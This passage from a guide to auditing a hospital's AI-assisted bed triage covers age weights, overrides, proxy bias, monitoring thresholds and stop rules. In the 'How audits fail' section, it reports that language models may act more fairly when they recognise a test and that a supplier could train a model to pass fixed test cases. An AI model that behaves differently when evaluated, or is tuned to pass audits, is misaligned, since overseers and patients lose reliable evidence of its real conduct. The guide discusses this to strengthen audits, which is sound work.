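The age weight and the overrides are departures, and together they reduced the expected number of lives saved by 1.02, just above the level at which the specification requires a review. The age weight accounts for only about half of that loss. The overrides also exceeded the limit of 0.06 per decision, so the board should look at them before it considers lowering the weight. The fault is an error, which the hospital should fix and report separately.

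Recalibration can change the total a great deal. If the estimated benefit for each of the 18 children was 9 percentage points too high, the age weight led to a loss of 2.16 expected lives (0.54 + 18 × 0.09). The board should see both the loss of 0.54 that it agreed to and the recalibrated loss that its patients bore.

Counting deaths would not reveal a loss of this size, because among 18 patients who each have a 75% chance of survival, the number of deaths typically varies by about two in either direction by chance.

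Adding up decisions one at a time also leaves out what happens to the bed afterwards. If the child needs it for three days and the adult would have needed it for ten, choosing the child frees the bed for someone else a week sooner. Replaying the year's arrivals under each rule would account for this, though it also requires predicting how long each patient would stay.

### Reviewing overrides and appeals

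Overrides are usually few enough for the auditor to read every one. The main task is to separate overrides that correct a medical error from those that depart from the triage rules. Staff may describe a departure as a correction, so a second clinician should review each file without seeing the patient's name or the original decision. If that clinician agrees with only a third of the corrections for patients in the news but nearly all of those for other patients, publicity has probably influenced the staff.

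The auditor should then count overrides in each direction. Suppose the system recommended the adult 150 times and the child 150 times, and staff overrode it 15 times in favour of the child and three times in favour of the adult. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Staff may know something about children that is not in the model, or they may be adding an age preference of their own to the approved one. The reasons they recorded should help the auditor tell which.

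Auditors should run the same checks on appeals and also review a sample of cases in which nobody appealed. If they find mistakes as often in those cases as in the appealed ones, the appeals process is mostly helping families who know how to use it.

### How audits fail

The most common mistake is probably to test the model but not how clinicians use it. In the MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, doctors saw a machine-learned risk score after their first assessment. The score predicted outcomes well, with an AUC of 0.84, but it changed treatment for only one of 644 patients, according to ReachMD. A bias in that score would have harmed hardly anyone, but it would affect almost every patient in a hospital where staff accept nearly every recommendation.

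Tests on records have a similar limit. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a model to imitate triage decisions in French hospital records and then swapped the patients' gender. It warns that the result is not yet an audit of practice, which would need a chart review, a comparison with outcomes, or clinicians to triage the cases again without knowing the patients' gender.

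Testing each part of a system separately can also miss problems. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested teams of language models that discussed 120 emergency cases before agreeing on a triage level. The tests covered five model families and four patterns of communication, and changed only the patient's race. All 20 combinations gave Black patients more urgent triage on average, though by less than a tenth of a triage level. Removing demographic words at the final stage did not help, because the earlier models' numbers already reflected that information. Some teams also showed a difference between the sexes that tests of the individual models had missed. A hospital that uses one model to extract facts and another to rank patients should therefore run the whole chain on both versions of each case.

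When a board has told the system to ignore age, proxies such as a dementia drug, a school's phone number or the word "retired" can still reveal it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect indicators of a patient's background and found that they led to discriminatory triage. An auditor can check for age proxies by training a simple model to guess age from the remaining inputs. If its guesses are usually within a few years, the triage system could also infer age. The auditor can then change details that suggest age but barely affect survival, such as by replacing "retired teacher" with "teacher", while holding predicted benefit fixed.

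A language model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Lukk's models split money equally when requests differed only in names, but not when the requests looked more realistic. An auditor can make a test harder to recognize by using real records, changing one detail among many, and sending the cases through the normal queue at ordinary times, marked so that they don't affect who gets a bed. The auditor can also compare the age weight estimated from test cases with the weight estimated from the system's real recommendations. If the first is 1.2 and the second is 1.5, the auditor can't rely on the test results to show how the system treats age in real cases.

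An update can invalidate an earlier audit. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran the Mount Sinai type of test on GPT-5 and found that it did no better than GPT-4o, and worse on some measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. A hospital should keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it after any change to the model, prompt or hosting service. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice before making such changes.

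### Who should audit, and when to stop the system

The supplier should not be the only auditor, since it wants to keep the contract, and neither should the board, which approved the rule. It makes sense for the hospital's statisticians to run the routine checks each month and for an outside team to repeat the full audit every year. The outside team needs the raw records and permission to submit its own cases. The hospital should also offer a public calculator, because outsiders found the age pattern in the UK liver score by running realistic patient profiles through it. US law already requires hospitals to look for tools that use age.

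The hospital should publish:

- the approved age weight and the estimated one, with its range
- calibration for each age group, with and without the bed
- the number of counterfactual pairs, the changes in each direction, and the changes when nothing differed
- the expected lives lost to each kind of departure, before and after recalibration
- the number of overrides and appeals, by age group and result
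- the date of every software change

It should keep the test cases themselves private, because a supplier could train its model to pass them. Individual overrides may also have to stay private, since their details could identify a child.

The board should decide what would stop the system before it sees any results. Young and Matthews set their thresholds in advance, treating changes in fewer than 5% of pairs as noise and in more than 15% as systematic bias. Those numbers would not suit a hospital. Gemini's noise was far below 5% and DeepSeek's apparently far above it, and a name that changed 4% of bed decisions would be unacceptable. It is better to compare each system with its own noise. The following rules are examples:

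| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A name, photograph or news story changes rankings more often than repeat runs do | Stop the system until the hospital finds the leak |
| The supplier has changed the model without notice | Stop until the system passes the fixed test cases |
| Predictions for an age group are wrong by more than 5 points, beyond what chance explains | Stop comparing that group with others, and use a triage committee |
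| The whole 95% range for the age weight is above the approved figure | Set the weight to 1 until someone explains the difference |
| Departures have cost one expected life this year | Continue, but review the rule within a month |

Rules like these will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). After a first alarm, the hospital could rerun the test on new cases within days and stop the system only if the result recurs. NICE's trigger similarly requires two low quarters in a row. An unexplained software change should stop the system at once, because the earlier tests no longer apply.

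If the system saves more lives than staff would without it, stopping it also leads to deaths, possibly more each week than a slightly excessive age weight does. For most faults in the weight, the hospital should therefore remove the weight and keep the survival predictions running. If the predictions are wrong, staff need another way to allocate beds that night, so the hospital should rehearse its manual procedure in advance.
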